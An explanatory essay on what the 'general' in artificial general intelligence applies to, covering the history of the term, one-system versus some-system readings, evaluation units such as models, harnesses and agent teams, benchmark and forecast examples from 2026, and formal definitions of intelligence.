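# Artificial general intelligence: what the word "general" applies to

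## What "general" was meant to mean, and three ways to read it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad, roughly human-level ability. Narrow AI, by contrast, is built or trained for one kind of task, such as playing chess or predicting the structure of a protein. Researchers agree on that contrast, but they differ on how many kinds of task an AGI must handle, how well it must handle them, and whether the ability must belong to one program, a group of programs that work together, or all the world's AI systems combined.

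Many claims about AGI depend on what is supposed to have the ability, but that question gets the least attention. In September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia announced that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the AGI era was beginning and let readers decide whether to credit Astra, its predecessor or its successor, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). Neither man named a test. By some older definitions, as Musser (2026) pointed out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, AGI arrived several years ago, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. Some of this confusion dates back to the first uses of the word "general" in AI.

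### From the General Problem Solver to Deep Blue

In 1957 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed a program they called the General Problem Solver, or GPS. Peter Norvig, in the textbook chapter *GPS*, described the vision behind it as a single program that could solve any problem, given a suitable description. Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw explained how GPS worked in a paper printed in the magazine *Computers and Automation* (1959).

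GPS represented a problem as a set of objects and a set of operators that turn one object into another. In chess the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves; in logic they are formulas and rules of inference. The program compared its current object with the target object, picked out the most important difference, and searched for an operator that reduces differences of that kind. If the operator did not fit the current object, the program treated making it fit as a smaller problem and approached it in the same way. The paper gives the example of a parent who has to get a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can change, but the car needs a battery. A repair shop has batteries, and the parent can reach the shop by telephone.

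Newell, Shaw and Simon called GPS "general" because they had separated the method of solving problems from the subject matter. Nothing in this procedure is specific to logic or chess, but somebody had to supply the subject matter each time. For symbolic logic, the programmers wrote in twelve operators, six kinds of difference between formulas, a table of which operators affect which differences, and a ranking of the differences by importance. GPS was one system if one counts only its core, but it looks more like a family of programs with a common part if one also counts what people added for each subject. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, grant that it solved simple puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, but object that it learned nothing and that its rigidity limited the problems it could handle.

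The field then turned to narrower work. Wang and Goertzel, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a volume on the theory of AGI, attribute this to the failure of GPS and other ambitious projects to meet their goals, which made most researchers wary of trying again. Nilsson (2013), in *Applications and Specializations*, says that researchers moved from toy puzzles to problems of practical importance after the early 1970s, and that success there encouraged them to specialise. The two accounts are compatible, and both are probably right.

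Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, is the usual example of the result. In May 1997 it beat Garry Kasparov, the first time a reigning world champion had lost a match to a computer under tournament conditions. The physics society APS puts its speed at 200 million positions a second, against about three for Kasparov. Chess had long been considered an ideal test of whether a computer could rival the human brain, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*. But the machine could only play chess. Campbell, a member of the IBM team, told AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* that the engineers had built knowledge of good and bad chess positions into special-purpose hardware, and knowledge in that form is of no use for any other job. The historian Thomas Haigh, in Live Science's *What Is Intelligence?*, called Deep Blue a departure from the older aim of building a machine capable of general-purpose reasoning.

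### Where the term came from

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" dates from the same year. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about war that he wrote for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. He meant AI systems that were at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, could pick up general knowledge and reason with it, and were "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. They did not have to be conscious, as long as they could replace human brains in tasks from running a mine to flying an airplane or planning a battle.

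Gubrud wrote "systems", in the plural, so it is unclear whether his condition would be met if one system ran the mines and another planned the battles. The clause about general knowledge suggests that each system should be broad, but enough specialized systems would together satisfy the clause about operations. The difference hardly mattered for his argument, since a war machine that runs without people is dangerous whether one program controls it or a thousand do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more explicit a little later. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and deliberately left open whether it would be one computer or several connected ones (Bostrom, 1997).

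Gubrud's paper is not how the term spread. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad capabilities and had no good title. "Real AI" seemed too controversial. He asked friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Ray Kurzweil's "strong AI" was available, but it made existing systems "weak AI", which seemed an insult to their builders, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Only some years later did Goertzel learn of Gubrud's earlier use. (Articles sometimes place the coinage in the middle of the 20th century. The ambition is that old; no one has produced the phrase from that period.)

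The people who adopted the term "AGI" wanted something better than a full set of specialist systems. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) open the preface to *Artificial general intelligence* with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that the field had produced only "collections of dumb specialists in small domains". In their chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel define the goal as a software program, in the singular, that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of domains. Wang and Goertzel add that most AGI researchers do not believe that bundling special-purpose systems together can produce general intelligence.

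Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, objected to the contrast. She told Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that the term was a pejorative. She thought it arbitrarily split the field into people doing meaningful work and people wasting their time on small aims, though some of those aims, such as game-playing, later helped advance the whole field. Nilsson (1995), in *Eye on the Prize*, saw generality and specialisation as compatible. He expected a return to programs of general, humanlike competence and thought they would use specialised programs as tools, much as people do.

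### Some basic terms

A model is a program that gets its abilities from training on data. A general model is a single trained model that people can use for many unrelated tasks. The main examples are the large language models behind today's chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Much of it is ordinary programming, such as the loops, conditionals and Python interpreters that a speaker at the World Science Festival mentioned. An agent is a model that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools and seeing the results. A team of agents divides a task and exchanges results, with or without a coordinator.

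A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* compares it to a student exam. Transfer is when a system uses what it learned on one task to do better on another. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence* treats transfer as the mark of AGI and calls a system narrow if it cannot apply what it has learned to other tasks. A system could in principle be broad without much transfer if its makers had trained it on each task separately.

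Generality is the breadth of tasks a system can handle, not how well it does each of them. Musser contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. People often confuse breadth with skill, and assume that a startling result in one subject must mean the system is general.

### Three readings of the claim

Suppose people agree on a list of tasks with a pass mark for each, and someone says that AI can now do all of them. This could mean at least three things.

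1. The one-system reading: there is one system that can do every task.
2. The some-system reading: for every task, there is some system that can do it.
3. The field reading: one system, or several between them, can do every task within a field, such as materials science.

"Every task" here means every task on the list. None of the readings requires total generality, which Goertzel thinks no real-world intelligence will ever have.

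An invented example shows how much the readings can differ. In it, three standard kinds of narrow system each get the same three tasks.

| | Beat a chess champion | Predict a protein's structure | Translate a contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Protein-structure model | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Translation model | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Every column contains a pass, so for every task there is some system that can do it, and the some-system reading is true. No row consists only of passes, so the one-system reading is false. The field reading depends on the field, and it is true for chess because of the engine. The best single system passes one of the three tasks, while the set passes all three. The gap widens as tasks are added, each with its own specialist. With a hundred tasks and a hundred such specialists, the best single system would pass 1 per cent of the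 tasks and the set would pass 100 per cent.

The one-system and some-system readings use the same words and differ only in the order of "there is" and "for every". Logicians write "there is" as ∃ and "for every" as ∀. With P(s, t) for "system s passes task t", the two claims are:

- One-system: ∃s ∀t P(s, t)
- Some-system: ∀t ∃s P(s, t)

The first implies the second. If a single system passes every task, then every task has a system that passes it. The converse fails, as the table shows, just as everyone having a mother does not mean that one person is everyone's mother. The mistake is easy to make with AI because "AI" is a singular noun. "AI can beat champions at chess, predict protein structures and translate contracts" is a fair summary of the table, but it sounds like a description of one machine that can do all three.

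The field reading has the same ambiguity, because fields also divide into tasks. Pennachin and Goertzel observed in the 2000s that some programs were good at verifying theorems in particular sorts of logic, but none were good at logical-mathematical reasoning in general. One could redraw the table with only mathematical tasks in the columns. If every task belongs to some field, and AI systems together cover every field, then the some-system reading follows, but the one-system reading does not, because different systems may cover different fields.

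We could make the one-system reading true by adding a fourth program that recognises each kind of task and passes it to the right specialist, then calling the whole arrangement one system. The table would then have a row of three passes, although no program would be any better at chess or translation. This may be cheating, and Wang and Goertzel would presumably be unimpressed. Nilsson's general program with specialised tools is harder to dismiss, though it might look much the same from the outside. Whether the two cases differ depends on what the program in charge contributes beyond sorting the tasks, which we can't determine from the order of the quantifiers.

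### What depends on the reading

The readings imply different dates for AGI. The one-system claim implies the some-system claim, so the some-system claim cannot come true later than the one-system claim and may come true much earlier. In the table, the some-system claim became true on the day the last of the three specialists passed its task, while the one-system claim has not yet come true. Two forecasters could therefore name years decades apart while agreeing about what every individual system will be able to do and when.

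The three readings also call for different tests. Testing the one-system claim means running the same system on every task, and a single failure refutes the claim. To test the some-system claim, one can take the best result on each task from any system. A critic then has to find a task that every existing system fails, which is harder to show. Testing a field claim requires a list of the field's tasks, preferably one that somebody drew up before seeing the results. Records set by different systems support only the some-system claim.

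Who is responsible also depends on the reading. If one system is general, its developer is the natural party to ask for tests and to hold accountable for harm. If the ability is spread across the products of twenty companies, perhaps none of them has built anything general, and a law that puts duties on the developer of an AGI may apply to nobody. Pei Wang told Scientific American that how people understand the term could affect which systems a law covers and who answers for what those systems do, whether that is the developers, the people who compiled the training data, the person who typed the prompt, or the machine itself. He thinks it is impossible to write one regulation that fits all the definitions.

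## Deciding what is being judged: a model, an agent, a team or an industry

Aguilera Briones notes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three choices unspecified: which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. The phrase also leaves unspecified the unit of the claim, meaning the thing said to be general, which can be as small as a file of numbers or as large as the whole industry.

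### Five units, from weights to industry

The smallest unit is a model's trained weights, the numbers that training produces and that distinguish one model from another. A program has to feed the weights an input and use the output, so nobody can test them in complete isolation. But a tester can run two models in identical software and attribute the difference in their scores to the models. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks, comes close to testing bare models with its two older benchmarks, where the model receives a puzzle and returns an answer without any tools. Even then, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) acknowledges that a company may run its own tools behind the interface it offers to outsiders.

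The next thing that can be judged is the model in its harness, which is what most people use. A pass belongs to the combination, so if different companies built the two parts, they share the credit. For example, Nvidia built a harness that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from scoring 30.2% on one benchmark to clearing every level, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Techniques can also move from the harness into the model. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, having a model write out its reasoning before it answers began as something outsiders built around OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI then developed the idea internally and eventually sold the result as a model, o1.

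When a team of agents solves a problem, the result shows that the whole arrangement can solve it, including the models, the number of copies, the way they exchange messages, and whoever hands out the work. It doesn't show whether one member could have solved it alone. Testing that takes a separate run with a single agent, and researchers have made such comparisons.

A company can be judged by its whole set of models, released and unreleased. The set can do a task if any one of its models can, or if several can together, and the credit goes to the company rather than to any one product. An investor or a government may want to judge the whole set, but the result is less useful to a customer, who can't buy the unreleased models.

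The largest unit is every AI system in the world, which is the broadest form of the some-system reading. A pass by this unit shows how far the technology has come, but no single developer can take credit for the result.

As with the one-system and some-system readings, if a smaller unit succeeds, so does the larger unit that contains it, but not the reverse. Teams are a partial exception, because a team with one capable member may still fail if its agents get in one another's way.

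### One model in two harnesses

The best-known score behind the AGI claims of September 2026 came from ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small video games that come without instructions. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player has to work out by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning, then complete a series of levels. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols so that knowledge from books would be little help. They published 25 of the games and reserved 55 for testing commercial models and another 55 for a competition. The design reflects the view of François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, that intelligence is efficiency at learning new skills.

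The scoring follows that view. If people typically need *h* actions to finish a level and the model needs *a*, the model scores (*h*/*a*)² for the level, with a cap for models that beat the human figure. A model that takes 100 actions where people take 10 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, unfinished levels count as zero, and the total is an average over the games. A score of 25% could mean that a model finished every level but took twice as many actions as people do. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score.

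The choice of unit also matters when judging people. ARC Prize reports that humans can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it, so no one person had to solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

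When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best of four leading models scored 0.5%. In September, ARC Prize reported two sets of results for OpenAI's new model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, both on the 55 games for commercial models. One set came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. The other came from what it calls a Provider Adapter, which uses the memory features OpenAI designed for its own models.

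| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

People usually quote 62.7% and 99.9%, the best score in each column, but those runs differed in reasoning effort as well as harness. At equal effort, the adapter added 36 points at the maximum setting and 45 at the high setting. With the adapter, the extra reasoning made little difference to Astra's score.

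OpenAI had explained the reason in July, after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly on the games. The standard harness discarded the private reasoning that the model wrote before each move, so the model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest parts. Sol therefore had to work out the game again at every move from an incomplete record. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning from one move to the next and a summary replaced the older parts of the record when it grew too long. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

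The case for using the 62.7% score is that a common interface allows a fair comparison between companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. ARC Prize also had a reason to distrust harnesses. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build some using three of the public games, then tested them on the rest. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. Such a harness contains strategies that people worked out, so a high score partly measures how clever those people were.

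That objection is weak against the adapter, which contains no strategy for any game and only keeps the model's earlier reasoning available to it. OpenAI trains and sells its models to work with that reasoning in view, so the standard harness tests them under a condition that users can avoid. The comparison with people also supports using the adapter, because ARC Prize's human testers had no notepad but could remember their thinking from one move to the next.

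So 99.9% better shows whether a system that people can use today learns these games efficiently, while 62.7% is the better figure for comparing Astra with another company's model. Neither is a score for the weights alone. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result, and says it is not claiming Astra is AGI because the games, unlike the world, have fixed rules and definite goals.

Comparing figures from different columns is misleading. Many outlets, including TNW, set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW later pointed out that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still an enormous improvement. TNW also drew too sharp a distinction when it concluded that an assembled system had scored 99.9% while the product on sale is a model. By TNW's own account, the adapter uses documented features that any developer can call, so OpenAI sells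 most of the assembly too.

In a third set-up, Astra could also write and run code. For a maze game with guards and patrols, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict where the patrols would go. ARC Prize credits those results to the model and its tools together, because the human testers had no such tools. That seems a sound rule for comparing Astra with people, although here the model made many of the tools itself.

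### Who solved the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it need not, because a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time. This settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars. The proof appeared within a week of Astra's release, while people were arguing about whether Astra was AGI, and it was easy to assume that Astra had found it.

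OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) attributes the proof to agents running on an unreleased model that was "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". Astra later translated the finished proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and verified it, which took 17 hours. This is serious work, but it is a different achievement from finding the proof.

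The discovery can't be credited to the unreleased model alone either. OpenAI was still training it, and staff replaced it with a further-trained version during the effort. The group that found the proof had around 10,000 agents working at once, and they exchanged 2.7 million messages. The solution came about 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI reports no attempt by a single agent, so nobody can tell from its account whether the team was necessary or merely faster.

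People also steered the work. They asked some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to disprove it. After a team of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents over from other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution to start from. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the agents. The winning group had received this kind of help.

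Some of the credit belongs to two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to their earlier work, in which they combined infinitely many well-behaved layers to build flows that break down. Their version needed a force that was not smooth, and the AI teams took the remaining step of making it smooth.

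The smallest unit of AI that covers both the proof and its formalisation is therefore OpenAI's set of models, working in a team under human direction. A related result needs a larger unit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic solved a different version of the Euler problem with the help of a variety of models, including OpenAI's, so no single company can claim the result for its own models. It shows what AI systems in general could do when used by two mathematicians.

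### How the wording of a forecast fixes the unit

Forecasts of AGI have the same problem, since a few words in the question can change what is being judged. In late 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked AI researchers when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They also asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

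Both questions refer to "unaided machines", in the plural. The occupations question is, if anything, more permissive about units, because "for any occupation, machines could be built" allows a different machine for each job. On units alone, its date should be no later than the other. The obvious difference is that one question is about tasks and the other is about occupations. A researcher who can easily imagine a machine doing each thing a surgeon does may still find it hard to accept the idea of a machine surgeon.

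Grace and colleagues say they do not know what caused the gap, which also exceeded sixty years in their 2016 and 2022 surveys. They mention other possible causes. Before the occupations question, respondents had to think about four specific jobs and name one that would be among the last to become automatable. Only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have been thinking about when employers would adopt the machines, although they were instructed not to.

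The plural in both questions leaves the unit open, so one respondent may have pictured a single machine that does everything, and another may have pictured many specialized machines. The year 2047 combines their answers, and nobody knows how many respondents pictured each.

In a 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) asked when machines would be "collectively able" to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This definition is easier to meet than the "unaided machines" wording of a 2016 survey, because it judges all machines together and leaves out the last tenth of tasks. Yet the even-odds date was 2060, almost the same as the 2058 that Zhang and colleagues calculated from the 2016 survey. Different people answered the two surveys, three years apart, so the comparison is rough, but it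 gives some reason to doubt that respondents attend closely to definitions.

A question on the forecasting site Metaculus, reproduced in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, goes to the other extreme and requires "a single unified software system". The system must be able to pass a long conversation test against expert-minded judges, assemble a complicated model car, answer questions in many subjects and solve programming problems. It must not "simply be cobbled together as a set of sub-systems", so the specialists with a dispatcher from the previous section would not qualify even if they passed all four tests. To show that it is unified, the system should be able to, for example, explain its answers or report on its progress while it builds the car. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, an easier question about "weakly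 general" AI, has the same clause. Its tests include school mathematics and an old Atari game. A language model and a game-playing program might pass those two tests between them, but that would not settle the question because they are not a unified system.

In the second half of 2026, Metaculus listed a median date of November 2030 for the harder question and September 2027 for the easier one. Requiring a single system makes a question harder, other things being equal, yet the 2030 date, which has that requirement, is 17 years earlier than the researchers' 2047. However, the Metaculus question requires passing four tests rather than doing every task, and its forecasters had seen nearly three more years of progress.

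The definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from a survey in April and May 2026, also applies to a single system. It requires "a commercially available AI system" that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts' median date was 2050, on the assumption that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Superforecasters, people with strong records at prediction, gave 2047. The words "commercially available" exclude any model that a company uses only internally, so OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model would not have counted when it found the proof, even if it had met the other requirements.

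*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out a bet between Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, about ten difficult tasks. Marcus agreed to pay $2,000 to charity if "there exist AI systems that can perform 8 of the 10 tasks" by the end of 2027, and Brundage agreed to pay $20,000 if not. *2025 in AI predictions* records a separate prediction by Marcus for 2025, that "No single system will solve more than 4" of the same tasks. Suppose two systems each solved four tasks, with no overlap. Together they would have solved eight, though neither would have solved more than four. To settle who pays, the judges would have to decide whether "systems" in the bet means each system separately or all of them together.

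### Adding up feats and crediting one system

The usual mistake in claims that AGI exists is to credit one system with the achievements of several. In September 2026, the argument was roughly that AI learns unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people need, AI has solved a Millennium problem, and Astra is the latest AI, so Astra can do both. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) objected that capabilities shown by multiple systems are not necessarily capabilities of Astra, and used the Navier–Stokes proof as its example. Yet in the society's own table of Astra's results, the Turing test entry reads "Prior GPT evidence", with an asterisk, because the evidence came from an earlier model. The society disclosed this, but a reader who skims the column will credit Astra.

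Brand names make it easier to credit one system with the achievements of several. "GPT-6" or "Claude" may refer to a model run at different settings or in different harnesses, or to a product that hands some of its work to other models. A reader can guard against this by noting, beside each achievement, the exact model, the harness, the number of agents and the help they had from people. If no single combination of these produced all the achievements, the evidence is for a set of systems.

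OpenAI's unreleased model may be able to do everything Astra can and prove theorems as well, as a defender of the September claims might argue on the grounds that it is stronger. But that is a claim about the unreleased model, and OpenAI's announcement of the proof gave no ARC-AGI-3 score for it. Stronger models also don't always keep every ability of weaker ones. TNW reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found Astra worse than the model it replaced at banking support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning over long documents.

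## Choosing a definition: which tasks, how well, and done or learned

Two people can judge the same model in the same harness and still disagree about whether it is an AGI, because they have different tasks or pass marks in mind. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) sort the published definitions by whether an AGI must be able to do its tasks straight away or only to learn them, and by the scope of those tasks, which can be anything at all, anything important, anything people can do, or anything important that people can do. The classification is useful even to readers who reject the paper's larger argument that most of these definitions are incoherent or unworkable.

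Four definitions come up most often. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) scores an agent by how well it achieves goals in every environment that a computer could simulate. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) scores a system by how efficiently it learns new skills. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) sets out a grid of performance against breadth. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI by the ability to do economically valuable work.

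| Definition | Tasks | Done or learned | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Anything a computer can simulate | Done | No pass mark |
| Chollet | A chosen scope, preferably human tasks | Learned | No pass mark |
| Morris and colleagues | Non-physical tasks | Done, though learning new skills is one of the tasks | Five levels |
| OpenAI | Economically valuable work | Done | Better than humans |

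Two of these definitions are scales that can rank systems but set no threshold for AGI, so anyone who wants to use them to announce an AGI has to add one.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter boiled down a collection of informal definitions to the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To make this exact, they used a set-up from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains programs by reward. An agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in. Its score is

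Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent.
- μ is an environment, meaning the rules that settle which observations and rewards follow from the agent's actions. The rewards define the goal.
- Σ is a sum over E, the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
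- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58. The weighting favours agents that, like most people here, choose the simpler pattern.

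Suppose only two environments exist, both adapted from examples in the paper. In each, the agent presses button A or button B every turn. In the switching game, the agent receives a reward of 2^(−k) on turn k if it presses a different button from last time. In the slide game, the agent starts at the bottom of a slide. If it presses B on turn k, it rests there and receives 2^(−k−4). If it presses A, it climbs and receives nothing. On the next turn it slides down, whichever button it presses, and receives 2^(−k), where k is the number of that turn. Suppose the switching game has a complexity of 3 bits and the slide game 5 bits (invented figures), so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32.

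| What the agent does | Reward, switching game | Reward, slide game | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rests in both (B, B, B…) | 0 | 1/16 | 0.002 |
| Climbs in both (A, A, A…) | 0 | 1/3 | 0.010 |
| Switches in the first, rests in the second | 1/2 | 1/16 | 0.064 |
| Switches in the first, climbs in the second | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.073 |

The last score is 1/8 × 1/2 + 1/32 × 1/3. It could come from an agent that has understood both games or from a program that blindly presses A, B, A, B. The program gets this score because it switches every turn and happens to press A whenever it is at the bottom of the slide. Only tests in other environments would reveal the difference, which is a good reason to include every computable environment in the sum.

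The full sum gives specialized systems low scores. Chess takes many bits to describe, so its weight is tiny, and Deep Blue scores little on other tasks. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue has less universal intelligence than a very basic learning program that keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation. They point out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

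The formula leaves out what happens inside the agent, how much computation it uses, and whether anyone cares about the tasks. It isn't tied to human ability, and Legg and Hutter suspect that people might not score especially well. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for an arbitrary environment. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the definition into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

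The weights can also be disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Swapping the two weights in the example would change the ranking: the agent that always climbs would score 0.042 and overtake the one that switches and then rests, which would score 0.023.

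The same agent, π, appears in every term, so the definition applies to a single system. But it doesn't depend on how the agent works inside, so a hundred specialists behind one interface would count as one agent, provided something in the arrangement could work out from the observations and rewards which specialist to use.

### Efficiency at learning

Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by performance because developers can improve a system's performance with training data or built-in knowledge without making the system more intelligent. Nobody is born knowing chess, so we can infer that a person who plays it well is good at learning, but a chess program's skill may reflect the intelligence of its programmers instead. On his view, skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range.

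His formula gives each task a contribution of roughly

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and averages this over all the tasks in a chosen scope. Value is how much the evaluator cares about the task. Skill is the level the system has to reach. Priors are the part of the solution that the system had before training, and experience is the relevant information, new to the system, that it received during training. The full version also averages over the possible courses of training, and those that don't get the system to the required skill add nothing.

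Generalisation difficulty measures how much the test differs from the practice. Suppose a system learns that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are labelled "true". If the test then includes −0.1 labelled "true", the simple rule fails, while a longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds. If the simplest solution to the practice also passes the test, the difficulty is zero and passing is no evidence of intelligence.

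Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task of difficulty 0.3 (all the figures are invented). The first has priors of 0.2 and needs 0.3 of experience, so its score is 0.3 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6. The second has priors of 0.6 and needs 0.4 of experience, so its score is 0.3 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.3. The second therefore counts as half as intelligent on this task, even though both perform equally well.

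Chollet offers this as a definition researchers can use, not as the only correct one. He recommends testing machines on human-like tasks that assume only what people probably have from birth, such as a basic grasp of objects, agents, small numbers and space. The ARC-AGI-3 games follow that advice, and their scoring penalises wasted moves. But moves measure only experience within the game. The score doesn't divide by a model's priors, which include whatever it absorbed in training. Nobody could do that division exactly, because the formula also relies on the lengths of shortest programs, which can't be computed in general.

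Under this definition, a system that could already do everything expertly would score badly, because it would have nothing left to learn. That makes the definition awkward for anyone who wants to know whether a machine can do a job. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, is favorable to the definition but questions whether the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. That doubt seems right, because learning efficiently and knowing a great deal are both good evidence of intelligence.

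The formula scores one system over the whole scope, but that system may not be the product on sale. In Chollet's terms, a training procedure that produces a game-playing network is the intelligent system, and the network is only a "skill program". A language model that picks up a new task during a conversation fits neither label neatly.

### A grid of levels

Morris and colleagues rate performance and generality separately. At every level except the lowest, they compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would judge its English writing only against people fluent in English. The examples below are from their grid, and the ratings of general systems are as of 2023.

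| Performance | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard |
| Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| Expert: at least the 90th | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| Exceptional: at least the 99th | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman: better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

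A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. The language models of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple coding but Emerging at most other tasks, so their overall rating was Emerging. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" best matches older ideas of AGI. A system doesn't have to do physical tasks or be conscious. It doesn't have to be in use either, because its level depends on what it could do. But it does have to be able to learn new skills, so the grid covers learning as well as doing.

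The paper doesn't list the tasks or say what share of them a system has to pass, except that it should be very high and probably below 100%. Two people could therefore use the grid in good faith and give the same model different levels. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes five grades of generality, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes this as a response to the grid having only two columns. The extra grades would help with a system that handles, say, half of all office work, because such a system is neither narrow nor general in any ordinary sense.

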